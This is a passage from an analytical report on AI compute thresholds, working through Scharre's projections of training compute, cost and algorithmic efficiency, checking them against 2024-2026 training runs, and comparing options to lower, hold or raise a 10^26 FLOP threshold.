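| | FLOP | 1.8 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 2.6 × 10^28 | 2.0 × 10^29 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
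| Slowing cost growth and a hardware limit | Cost | $220 million | $1.2 billion | $4.3 billion | $12 billion | $30 billion |
| | FLOP | 1.8 × 10^26 | 2.6 × 10^27 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 8.1 × 10^28 | 2.1 × 10^29 |

(Scharre shows compute under slowing cost growth only as a chart. The numbers in that row come from multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in price-performance.)

Slower spending delays the thousandfold increase over GPT-4's compute by only two years, from 2028 to 2030. The delay lowers the cost of a run that size from around $10 billion to $4.3 billion, because a dollar buys more computing by 2030. With the hardware limit, compute in 2030 is 900 times GPT-4's, slightly short of a thousandfold increase. All three scenarios thus put an increase of roughly that size between 2028 and about 2030, at a price a large company could already afford in 2023.

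The scenarios are much less informative about the 2030s. By 2036, the first and third differ by a factor of more than 1,000 in compute. The arbitrary choice of 1.5 months also has a much larger effect on projected cost. When Scharre used 0.5 months instead, the projected cost of a run in 2036 was $400 billion, and with 2.5 months it was $8 billion. For 2027, the same two values give $2.3 billion and $800 million.

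All three scenarios omit some limits, including data. In 2022 researchers showed that the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute because its developers had used four times as much text. They concluded that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. Scharre notes that language datasets were doubling only every 16.4 months, much more slowly than compute. But the gap is smaller than this suggests, because training compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens. If both grow equally, data has to double only once for every two doublings of compute, or every 14 months.

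The total stock of text is a more serious constraint. Scharre cites an estimate that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026, though they can also use video, private data and AI-generated text. Engineering is another possible limit. Scharre suggests that raising the money for 100,000 chips may be easier than linking them into a working cluster.

### How errors grow

If GPT-4 cost $100 million instead of $50 million, every later cost in the projection would double, but the error would stay at a factor of two. Likewise, the threefold range in Epoch AI's cost estimate for GPT-4 stays threefold from 2024 to 2036.

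Scharre combines the uncertainties in the compute and chip trends using the standard formula for independent errors, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 7.3 to 13.5 months for the doubling time of cost. At those rates, a run would cost between $1.1 billion and $15 billion in 2027. Because an error in the growth rate compounds, the range widens to between $7 billion and $450 billion by 2030.

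Such a range looks almost useless for planning, but the dates are much steadier than the amounts. The time to reach a given cost is

months = doubling time × log2(target cost ÷ starting cost)

A cost of $20 billion is 400 times the starting cost, or 8.6 doublings. At 9.7 months per doubling, costs would reach that level in 84 months, in 2029. They would reach it in 2027 at the fast rate and in 2032 at the slow rate. The dates for compute vary less. The largest run reaches 10^28 FLOP in 2028 at the central rate, in 2027 at the fast rate and in 2029 at the slow rate. Scharre concludes that uncertainty about growth shifts most milestones by one to three years either way. Stating the uncertainty in years is more useful to a regulator deciding when to revisit a threshold.

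The confidence interval reflects only how precisely the past trend can be estimated from the data, not the chance that the trend will change. Scharre lists that chance as a separate source of uncertainty but quantifies it only in the scenarios. Earlier forecasts suggest that it can be the largest source.

### Earlier forecasts

In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold in about six years, doubling every 3.4 months. Scharre describes several attempts to predict where that growth would lead.

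Ryan Carey assumed that training compute would double every 3.5 months, and started from a cost of $10 million in 2018. Costs would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the most a private company could spend at $20 billion and the most a government could spend at $200 billion. Costs would reach the first limit in 2021 or 2022 and the second about two years later. Even chips a thousand times cheaper than expected would delay those dates by only three to four years. The final run for GPT-4, the largest model of 2022, cost about one four-hundredth of Carey's limit for a private company.

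Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of CSET did a similar calculation in 2022. They found that if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, a single training run would cost more than annual US GDP by June 2026, or by May 2027 at the latest.

Carey, Lohn and Musser made their forecasts to show that the growth could not last, and they were right. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues then looked at 98 models and found that training compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022, but only every ten months for the largest models from late 2015. Epoch AI later revised the ten-month figure to 7.0 months, which Scharre used. The published doubling time for the largest models thus went from 3.4 months to ten and then to seven within about five years. Compute grows more than elevenfold a year with a doubling time of 3.4 months and 2.3-fold with one of ten months.

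Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast was the exception because it was based on much slower growth. Cotra expected a run to cost between $300 million and about $1 billion by 2025, and hundreds of billions by around 2040, if the economic incentive was strong enough. Costs would double roughly every two years over that period, and governments would spend no more than about 1 percent of national income. Cotra's range for 2025 has held up well so far.

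### The training runs of 2024 to 2026

Any comparison with actual training runs relies on outside estimates because laboratories usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged this and said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

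The largest run that Epoch AI knows of is the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 24 times GPT-4's compute. The formulas above give the projected values for each year:

| Late in the year | Constant growth | Slowing cost growth | Largest known run around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3, released early in 2025) |
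| 2025 | 7.4 × 10^26 | 4.7 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) |
| 2026 | 2.4 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 (still Grok 4) |

The projection was accurate at first. The first known run above 10^26 FLOP came about a year later than projected, but it was large enough to make up for the delay. The scenario with slowing cost growth is almost exactly right for 2025. The largest known run then stopped growing, and by late 2026 it is a fifth of the size projected under constant cost growth and less than half of the size projected under slowing growth. An undisclosed run may be larger. But according to IT之家, McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models of 2026 stayed below 10^26 FLOP, so a leading model does not have to exceed the largest known run.

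Epoch AI now estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four- to sixfold. That is a doubling every 5.2 months, faster than the 7.0 months in Scharre's projection. But extrapolating from GPT-4 at this rate gives a run of 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP in 2026, about 26 times the largest known run.

The explanation is that GPT-4 used ten times as much compute as the trend for large models, and other models took the next few years to close the gap. A trend that starts at a tenth of GPT-4's compute and grows fivefold a year reaches 2.6 × 10^26 in 2025, within a factor of two of Grok 4's compute. Scharre started too high for a typical large model and used a growth rate that now looks too low, and for a few years the two errors roughly canceled out.

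There is less evidence on cost. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database through July 2026 and finds that the highest cost has grown about tenfold since GPT-4, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Scharre projects a 13-fold increase by 2025 and a 31-fold increase by 2026 if costs grow at a constant rate, or 8-fold and 14-fold increases if cost growth slows. The observed increase again fits the slower scenario better.

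These figures also allow a rough check on the projection's assumption about chip price-performance. If Grok 4's training run was the most expensive, developers got 24 times the compute for ten times the money, so price-performance improved about 2.4-fold in three years. The assumed doubling time of 25.2 months implies a 2.7-fold improvement. Given how uncertain all the estimates are, the assumption seems to have held.

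Epoch AI found that about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018 came from longer training runs. Developers cannot extend runs forever, since at some point it is better to start later with better chips and methods. If runs stop getting longer, that could also slow the growth of compute after 2027, unless developers build clusters faster or spread a run over several of them.

### Spending beyond the assumed limit

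Company budgets now far exceed those in the projection. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centers, expected to invest nearly $700 billion in AI in 2026. Some of that pays for leases, power contracts and maintenance rather than computing power. Divided among five companies, the total would still average about $140 billion each, seven times the $20 billion that Scharre used as the private limit.

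At least one AI developer has passed the limit as well. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion. The company spent $433 million in all of 2023, when it depended on its investors.

Scharre's report noted that revenue from AI could allow companies to spend more than tens of billions of dollars, but its projections left that revenue out. There may be a new limit not far above current spending. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their savings. A case study of Anthropic on the same page nevertheless concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate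 obstacle to more compute.

So the spending limit was far too low, yet the largest known training run is smaller than projected, because a final training run takes up only a small part of a company's computing budget. A run costing $400 million would be 1 percent of what Anthropic now spends in a year. The rest goes to research experiments, other models and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that customer demand is growing much faster than the supply of chips. Scharre had warned that many laboratories could already afford larger runs than they chose to train. The projection was weak because it assumed that the final run would keep growing along with the rest of the budget.

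The hardware for much larger runs exists. Epoch AI describes a $35 billion data center in New Carlisle, built by Amazon for Anthropic, with the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each of these sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, around 40 percent of an H100's top speed, the site would perform 2.4 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, which is Scharre's constant-growth figure for 2026. The construction cost, spread over four years, comes to about $2.4 billion for those 100 days, compared with a projected $1.5 billion.

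Data centers are also growing at the rate the projection assumed for training runs. Epoch AI reports that the largest one has doubled in size every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the largest data center in late 2028 could train a model with 1,000 times GPT-4's compute in about 100 days, provided its owner used the whole site for that run.

However, leading developers may not be able to keep up that pace for long. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, while the computing power of all AI chips sold grows about 2.5-fold. Their share of the world's AI compute therefore has to keep rising. It can still do so, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20 to 30 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Once their share can rise no further, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply.

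Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, cites an estimate by Sevilla and colleagues that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be possible by 2030. The run would require a data center drawing 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power plants produce, and hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment. This estimate is close to Scharre's constant-growth figure for 2030 and about ten times the figures in the slower scenarios. It is an estimate of what developers could do if they chose to, and Scharre's numbers are best read the same way.

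The thousandfold milestone requires less compute, 42 times that of Grok 4. If no run larger than Grok 4's has taken place by December 2026, the largest run would have to double about every nine months to reach the milestone by the end of 2030. That is slower than the past trend and matches the rate at which Epoch AI finds new computing capacity is growing worldwide. Reaching it by the end of 2028 would take a doubling every four and a half months, which would require a developer to devote a much larger share of its chips to one model.

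## Why a fixed threshold erodes

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP becomes less useful over time even if the largest training runs stop growing. Chips get cheaper, so more developers can afford a run of that size, and the rule covers more of them. Training methods also improve, so developers can train a model below the threshold that matches one trained above it a few years earlier. The rule then misses models as capable as those it was meant to cover.

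In Scharre's projections, three quarters of the halvings in the cost of a given capability come from better methods and one quarter from cheaper chips. How fast a threshold erodes therefore depends mostly on how fast methods improve, which is the least certain of the growth rates Scharre uses.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If a new method gets the same test score from half as many operations, algorithmic efficiency has doubled:

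gain in algorithmic efficiency = compute needed with the old methods ÷ compute needed with the new ones

The name is a little misleading, because the gains come from changes to the neural network's design and training procedure as well as from algorithms in the narrow sense. Estimates often also include gains from better training data, since a developer who filters out poor text needs fewer operations to reach the same score.

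A developer can use the gain to train an equally good model with less compute, or to get a better model from the same compute. Leading laboratories keep adding compute as their methods improve, so their models benefit from both. To put the two on one scale, Scharre uses effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2022

Effective compute is measured in "2022 FLOP equivalent", the number of operations a developer would have needed with 2022 methods. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, as Scharre assumes, it grows 7.2-fold in two years. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP in late 2024 would then have an effective compute of 7.2 × 10^26.

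### The millionfold figure

Training compute doubles every 7.0 months in the constant-growth projection, and algorithmic efficiency every 8.4 months. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their doublings add up:

1/7.0 + 1/8.4 = 0.1429 + 0.1190 = 0.2619 ≈ 1/3.8

Effective compute therefore doubles every 3.8 months, or grows almost ninefold a year. A millionfold increase takes about 20 doublings, or 76 months, so counting from GPT-4 in late 2022, it would be reached in early 2029. By then training compute would have grown about 1,900-fold and algorithmic efficiency about 530-fold. Scharre rounds this to a thousandfold increase in compute and a millionfold increase in effective compute by the late 2020s or early 2030s.

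The figure holds up when spending and chip improvement slow down, but only because Scharre lets algorithms keep improving at the old rate:

| Effective compute relative to GPT-4 | 2024 | 2027 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | 80 × | 50,000 × | 40 million × |
| Slowing cost growth and a hardware limit | 60 × | 20,000 × | 3 million × |

In the slower scenario, training compute in 2030 is about 900 times GPT-4's, and better algorithms multiply the effect of that compute by roughly 2,800. By the 2030s, algorithms account for most of the growth. The 95 percent confidence interval for the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency is 5.3 to 13 months. If compute keeps doubling every 7.0 months, the millionfold increase would come in late 2027 with the shortest doubling time in that range and in mid-2030 with the longest.

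In the headline of a press release about the findings, CNAS (2024) described AI models as "One Million Times More Powerful by 2030", but the text refers to a million times more effective compute. Effective compute measures the input to training, expressed as the amount of compute that would produce the same result with 2022 methods. Performance rises much more slowly. If, for illustration, every tenfold increase in effective compute cut a model's prediction errors by 10 percent, a millionfold increase (six tenfold steps) would still leave 0.9^6, or 53 percent, of the errors.

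Test scores cannot grow a millionfold, because they stop at 100 percent. Scharre cites research by David Owen, who found that language models' average benchmark performance follows an S-curve as the models grow, rising fastest in the middle and then leveling off.

Some of the confusion comes from the report itself. Its formula labels effective compute "performance", and its conclusion mentions a system with a million times the performance of GPT-4. That figure refers to effective compute, and Scharre declines to predict what such a system could do. He does argue that scaling up has brought entirely new abilities in the past as well as better scores, so "vastly more powerful" may turn out to be a fair description.

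### What cheaper chips do to the threshold

Scharre projects that a 10^26 run would first take place in early 2024 and cost $155 million. From then on the number of operations stays the same and only their price falls. Price-performance doubles every 25.2 months, so after *m* months the run costs

$155 million ÷ 2^(*m*/25.2)

Over five years, or 2.4 doublings, the cost falls by a factor of 5.2, to $30 million in 2029. With the confidence interval for chip improvement, 1.6 to 2.91 years per doubling, the 2029 cost ranges from about $18 million to $47 million.

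The decline is fairly slow. At the central rate, the run would still cost $10 million in 2032, and Scharre concludes that relatively few developers could afford one in the 2020s. If the starting price were instead $70 million, Heim and Koessler's estimate for a 10^26 run, also from 2024, the cost would fall to $10 million more than two years earlier.

Cheaper chips only increase the number of developers who have to comply. They don't exempt any model from the rule, because a training run of 10^26 operations is above the threshold whatever it costs.

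### What better algorithms do to it

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations itself. The compute needed to match a 10^26 model of early 2024 is

10^26 ÷ 2^(*m*/8.4)

Each of those operations also gets cheaper as chips improve. To find how fast the cost of matching the model falls, add the two rates:

1/8.4 + 1/25.2 = 3/25.2 + 1/25.2 = 4/25.2 = 1/6.3

The cost halves every 6.3 months, and three of every four halvings come from algorithms. After two years it has fallen 14-fold, to $11 million. After four years it has fallen almost 200-fold, to $790,000. Scharre gives these results as around $10 million by 2026 and less than $1 million by 2028. The formulas give the following values for each year:

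| Early in | Cost of a 10^26 FLOP run | Compute needed to match a 10^26 model of 2024 | Cost of matching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $155 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | $155 million |
| 2025 | $111 million | 3.7 × 10^25 | $41 million |
| 2026 | $80 million | 1.4 × 10^25 | $11 million |
| 2027 | $58 million | 5.1 × 10^24 | $3.0 million |
| 2028 | $41 million | 1.9 × 10^24 | $790,000 |
| 2029 | $30 million | 7.1 × 10^23 | $210,000 |

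By early 2026, then, a developer could match the first models above the threshold with less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4. A rule based on 10^26 operations would not apply to that developer.

Scharre also writes that a 10^24 FLOP model in 2028 will perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model did in 2024. That is a 100-fold gain, but a doubling time of 8.4 months gives only a 52-fold gain in four years. A 100-fold gain takes 6.6 doublings, or about 4.7 years, which fits Scharre's dates if they run from spring 2024 to the last weeks of 2028. Elsewhere in the report, Scharre allows approximately five years for a gain of the same size. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the rate, since a 100-fold gain takes 2.9 years at the fast end of the confidence interval and 7.2 years at the slow end.

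Even if algorithmic efficiency doubled only every 13 months, the slow end of the range, a fixed threshold would erode quickly. Matching the 2024 model would cost about $3.2 million in early 2028, a fiftieth of the original cost.

High training costs restrict a capability to a few companies for only a few years, because the cost of matching any given model falls quickly. GPT-4 cost $50 million to train in 2022, and an equivalent model would cost $4 million in 2024 and $250,000 in 2026. Scharre projects that a frontier model in 2028 will cost about $10 billion to train, but that matching it will cost $160 million three years later and $10 million after five years.

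As training becomes more efficient, a fixed threshold corresponds to more capable models, with effective compute at the threshold rising by a factor of 2.7 each year. A model trained with exactly 10^26 FLOP in early 2028 would be as capable as one trained with 5 × 10^27 FLOP in early 2024. Models as capable as those the threshold first covered could then fall below it. Whether that is a problem depends on how dangerous those earlier models were. When Scharre wrote, nobody knew, because no publicly known model had reached 10^26 operations. The government had picked the number because it was higher than the compute used for any known model, without a specific hazard in mind.

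### Who can use the better methods

The projected fall in costs is based on any developer being able to get the latest chips and knowing the latest methods. Scharre doubts that this will remain the case. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun to withhold details of their most advanced models. If other developers cannot learn how those models work, they have to discover the methods themselves, and the cost of matching an old model falls more slowly. Data and engineering skill may also remain obstacles after compute has become cheap. But secrets leak, and researchers outside the leading companies can improve algorithms by working on smaller models.

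Scharre separately considers developers who can't get new chips, the situation American export controls are meant to create for Chinese companies. These developers still benefit from better algorithms. In the projection, a developer limited to chips from 2020 would have to pay more than $10 billion to match a $1.5 billion frontier model in 2026. Scharre writes that the cost would fall to about $50 million by 2030, entirely because of better algorithms.

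The report seems to overstate how quickly costs fall for a developer without access to better chips. In one example, the cost falls from $10 billion to $50 million in four years. That 200-fold drop combines the effects of better algorithms and better chips. Algorithms alone would reduce the cost 52-fold, to about $190 million. In another example, a model costs such a developer $120 billion in 2028 and $600 million in 2032, but the second figure should be about $2.3 billion. At the corrected rate, the developer would take about 16 months longer to reach the report's prices. Export controls would therefore delay the spread of capabilities somewhat more than the examples suggest, though the delay is still a matter of years.

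### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Nobody can observe algorithmic efficiency directly. Researchers have to compare models from different years and work out how much of the improvement did not come from compute. The answers vary with the task and the method, as the earlier studies that Scharre lists show:

- Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown looked at ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. The compute needed for a given score fell 44-fold from 2012 to 2019, which is a halving every 16 months.
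- Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu studied the same test and found a halving about every nine months.
- Florian Dorner studied systems that learn by trial and error. Efficiency doubled every 10 to 18 months on Atari games, and every 4 to 24 months on control tasks.

In a 2020 forecast, Ajeya Cotra assumed that efficiency would double only every two to three years. Cotra reasoned that people working on ImageNet could see quickly whether an idea helped, and that progress would be slower on new kinds of models. At that rate, a 100-fold gain would take 13 to 20 years, and lawmakers could almost ignore the erosion of a fixed threshold.

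Scharre's figure of 8.4 months comes from an early version of *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, Wikitext and Penn Treebank. It fits scaling laws to these results, with additional terms for progress over time, to separate the effect of better methods from the effect of larger models. It estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

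They also found that growth in compute had contributed more than algorithms to the overall improvement. This is consistent with Scharre's rates, under which compute accounts for 55 percent of the doublings in effective compute. The researchers call their benchmark data noisy, which helps explain the wide interval. The estimate covers pre-training, measured by how well models predict text, and leaves out gains from later phases such as reinforcement learning.

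A later estimate is much higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025, Ho and other colleagues put many benchmarks on a common scale, and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. That is a doubling every 4.6 months, a little faster than the fast end of the interval that Scharre used. The choice of rate makes a large difference to how long a threshold lasts:

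| Rate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Time for a 100-fold gain | Compute needed in early 2028 to match a 10^26 model of early 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 13 months (slow end of Scharre's interval) | 1.9 × | 7.2 years | 7.7 × 10^24 |
| Doubling every 8.4 months (Scharre's central rate) | 2.7 × | 4.7 years | 1.9 × 10^24 |
| Doubling every 5.3 months (fast end of Scharre's interval) | 4.8 × | 2.9 years | 1.9 × 10^23 |
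| Sixfold a year (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 6 × | 2.6 years | 7.7 × 10^22 |

If efficiency improves sixfold each year, developers could match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in early 2024 using 10^24 FLOP by the end of 2026, about two years earlier than Scharre projected. The table's last entry, which implies that the same capability would cost about $32,000 by 2028, is harder to believe because a rate measured over a few years may not hold across such a large range of compute.

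### Gains that depend on scale

The calculations above all assume that a better method helps a small training run as much as a large one, but many methods help small runs less. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes "scale-dependent" algorithms, which do little for small runs, or even make them worse, and help more as compute grows. The paper's example is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. With invented numbers, the paper illustrates how such a design might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25.

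Measurements on small models support the idea. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found a total efficiency gain of only 7.9-fold over LSTMs, an older type of neural network for language, at the performance of a model trained with 10^15 FLOP. The gain might be 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP, which is still less than the improvement in chips. The large gains in other estimates appear only at much larger scales.

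Most of the efficiency gains came from the switch from LSTMs to the Transformer, the design behind GPT-4 and its rivals. At the compute levels of 2023, the switch accounts for 72 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If the total gain were 1,000-fold, that would mean a 145-fold gain from the switch multiplied by a sevenfold gain from everything else. Most of the remainder came from the Chinchilla finding, which led developers to use more text and fewer parameters than a 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan had advised.

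Both changes had been made by 2022, when the projection starts, so an average that includes them will be too high for the years that follow unless another comparable change occurs. Reinforcement learning for reasoning models may be such a change, but it falls outside pre-training, so neither this work nor Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate would have captured it.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured gains in training efficiency by experiment. They took a published training recipe and a public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained small models with different combinations of the two and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two effects multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in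 six years, or doubled every 13 months. That is the slow end of the range Scharre used.

Whether gains come from data or recipes matters for erosion because the two may spread differently. Anyone can download a public collection of text and get much of the gain that Patel and Han measured. But a company with private data can keep that advantage even after rivals copy its algorithms.

Because efficiency gains depend on scale, very small developers are less likely to catch up on the schedule in the tables. A university group with a budget for 10^20 FLOP may get little from a method that Anthropic or Google finds very useful. Scale dependence is less reassuring about models just below the threshold. A 10^24 FLOP run is 100 million times larger than the 10^16 FLOP runs at which the gain might be only 20-fold, and a developer who can afford it should benefit from most of the methods that work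 at 10^26. A fixed threshold will therefore probably erode first among well-funded developers whose models fall just short of it.

Scharre saw that if compute stops growing, algorithmic progress could either speed up or slow down. Researchers who cannot get more compute might put more effort into efficiency. But rapid progress in algorithms might itself depend on growing compute, which lets researchers try ideas at a larger scale and then reduce the compute that the successful ones need. If many methods work only in larger runs, slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and the threshold would erode more slowly.

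### Anthropic's models below the threshold

The clearest evidence of erosion is Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models stayed below 10^26 FLOP. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this on December 4 in a reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In November, Pachocki had published OpenAI's record of pre-training loss and proposed that laboratories use loss, among other measures, to set common limits on how fast they advance. backslashN quotes Kaplan's reply as saying that many of the Claude models used "considerably less" than 10^26. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress.

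Erosion was mostly a projection at first, but some of the world's best models now fall below a threshold that no known model had reached in 2023.

If algorithmic efficiency doubled every 8.4 months, as projected, a developer could match Grok-3, which used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, with only 10^26 FLOP after 18 months, in the second half of 2026. Anthropic surpassed Grok-3 with less than 10^26 FLOP, which is consistent with that rate or a faster one. But this compares two companies, so some of the difference reflects Anthropic's skill rather than progress over time. The disclosure also gives only an upper limit on compute, and calculating a rate would require exact figures for each model.

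The most likely exceptions are Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Nesov also guesses that methods that became available later in 2026 are about three times as efficient. If so, a developer using those methods could now build an equally good model with about 10^26 FLOP. These are an outsider's estimates, and Nesov lowered an earlier one for the Claude Opus 4 series after the disclosure.

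backslashN thinks the disclosure is very bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a group with a smaller, unmonitored cluster might soon be able to train a dangerous model. Nesov replies that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. If they first appear in models like Fable, a developer would still need a very large training run to reach them, even with the new methods.

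A small developer would also have great difficulty repeating Anthropic's results. By Scharre's figures, a training run of 10^26 FLOP still costs about $80 million in early 2026. Anthropic spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing, including experiments that make its final runs efficient, and it does not have to share what it learns. It may also have used larger models to train some of its smaller ones. Nesov speculates that Claude Opus 4.8 was partly distilled from Mythos 5.

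Anthropic's figures also show why the rate of erosion is hard to measure. A researcher who measured progress by loss, as Ho and colleagues did in 2024, would have found almost no improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7, although capability rose. Conversely, Radar Digital reports an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that the loss of OpenAI's models has been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, without a comparable acceleration in their capabilities. Researchers disagree about the reason. A regulator who wanted to correct a threshold for algorithmic progress would therefore get very different answers from loss and from capability.

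How much the erosion matters depends partly on how a rule uses the threshold. If Fable did take more than 10^26 FLOP, a rule that imposes duties on any developer with at least one model above the threshold would still cover Anthropic. A rule that applies only to the individual models above it would not cover most of the models the company released in 2026.

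## Ways to adapt a threshold: lower it, raise it or hold it

When a compute threshold becomes less effective, a government can lower or raise it, and the right direction depends on what the threshold is for. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since training a dangerous model may take less compute than before. Larger training runs and cheaper chips are reasons to raise it, since otherwise it will cover more and more ordinary models.

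### Two meanings of "frontier"

As Toner and Fist pointed out, "frontier" can mean the cutting edge or everything above a certain level of risk. A threshold that follows the cutting edge has to rise with the largest training runs, which double in size every 7.0 months in Scharre's projections. The compute needed for a given capability halves every 8.4 months, so a threshold that marks a level of risk has to fall. If both start at the same number, the first will be almost nine times the second after a year and 78 times after two.

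Toner and Fist also distinguish a "thin" frontier, which includes only models of unprecedented scale or ability, from a "thicker" one that also includes some models behind the leaders. The thresholds for both would rise at the same rate, but the thick frontier's would always be lower. The choice matters most to companies just behind the leader, because under a thin definition a company that matches the best model half a year late may have no duties.

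Heim and Koessler sorted models in a similar way in 2024, putting those above the existing frontier at 10^26 to 10^27 operations, those at the frontier at 10^25 to 10^26, and those just below it at 10^24 to 10^25. Biden's executive order covered only models above the frontier, which are few and the hardest to predict. The EU's AI Act also covered those at the frontier. A rule that also covered models just below the frontier would have the largest margin of safety and the most false alarms.

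They also argue that the EU threshold is meant to rise with the frontier. The Act applies to models with "high impact capabilities", which it defines by comparison with the most advanced models. If lawmakers had meant the most advanced models of a particular date, they reason, the Act would have named the date. However, the Act justifies the threshold by "systemic risk", which suggests a fixed threshold.

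### Scharre's three options

In March 2024, Scharre did not know whether a model trained with 10^26 FLOP would be dangerous. He expected the government to learn this gradually from developers' mandatory reports, and his options for adapting the threshold depend partly on what it learned.

If such models turned out to be dangerous, for example because they helped people develop biological weapons, the government might want to restrict their release. It might then have to lower the threshold as algorithms improved, or developers could soon build equally dangerous models without reaching it. But if the models proved harmless, or society found ways to protect itself, it might not matter that more people could build them.

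Regulators who want to cover only the most advanced models at any given time may have to raise the threshold as training runs grow.

Policymakers could also hold the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, which may slow the spread of capabilities more dangerous than those it first covered. Scharre projects that frontier models will take 10^28 FLOP to train by the late 2020s, and that better algorithms will need about another five years to reduce the compute needed for the same capability to 10^26. Until then, anyone who wants to match those models would have to cross the threshold.

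Holding the threshold has this effect only if the rule attached to it restricts what a company can do with its model. A company that just has to report its model can still publish the weights, and others can then use it without training their own. The delay could also be about two and a half years rather than five if algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, as the later estimate by Ho and colleagues suggests.

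Scharre does not choose among the options, but in the July 2023 CNAS comment, Fist and colleagues preferred raising the threshold. They wrote that the amount of compute that triggers a license could slowly increase "in line with AI capabilities and safety mitigations", so that the rule would not hold back smaller companies or work on less dangerous models.

A rising threshold is hard to reconcile with the rest of the comment, which defines frontier models partly by their potential for severe harm and warns that better algorithms will reduce the compute needed to build a dangerous one. That is an argument for lowering the threshold. Raising it makes sense only if safeguards improve faster than algorithms do. If the threshold doubled every year, developers without a license could train models with 5.4 times the effective compute of the year before, because each operation would also achieve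 2.7 times as much. Society would have to become able to cope with that much more capability every year.

The threshold that Fist and colleagues suggest as a starting point in their comment would rise in FLOP as developers switch to shorter numbers, without anyone deciding to raise it. It is set at 10^27 bit operations, which equals about 6 × 10^25 FLOP with 16-bit numbers. Operations on shorter numbers count for less, so a developer could perform 1.25 × 10^26 operations with 8-bit numbers, or 2.5 × 10^26 with 4-bit numbers, before reaching the threshold. Biden's order instead counted every operation equally, whatever the length of the numbers.

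### Six years of each option

Scharre's growth rates show how far apart the options lead. Starting from 10^26 FLOP in early 2024, the thresholds after *m* months are

lowered threshold = 10^26 ÷ 2^(*m*/8.4)

raised threshold = 10^26 × 2^(*m*/7.0)

A training run at the threshold initially costs $155 million. That cost halves every 6.3 months if the threshold is lowered, halves every 25.2 months if it is held, and doubles every 9.7 months if it is raised.

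| Option | | After 24 months (early 2026) | After 48 months (early 2028) | After 72 months (early 2030) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | FLOP | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^23 |
| | Cost of a run | $11 million | $790,000 | $56,000 |
| Hold | FLOP | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| | Cost of a run | $80 million | $41 million | $21 million |
| Raise | FLOP | 1.1 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^28 | 1.2 × 10^29 |
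| | Cost of a run | $860 million | $4.8 billion | $27 billion |

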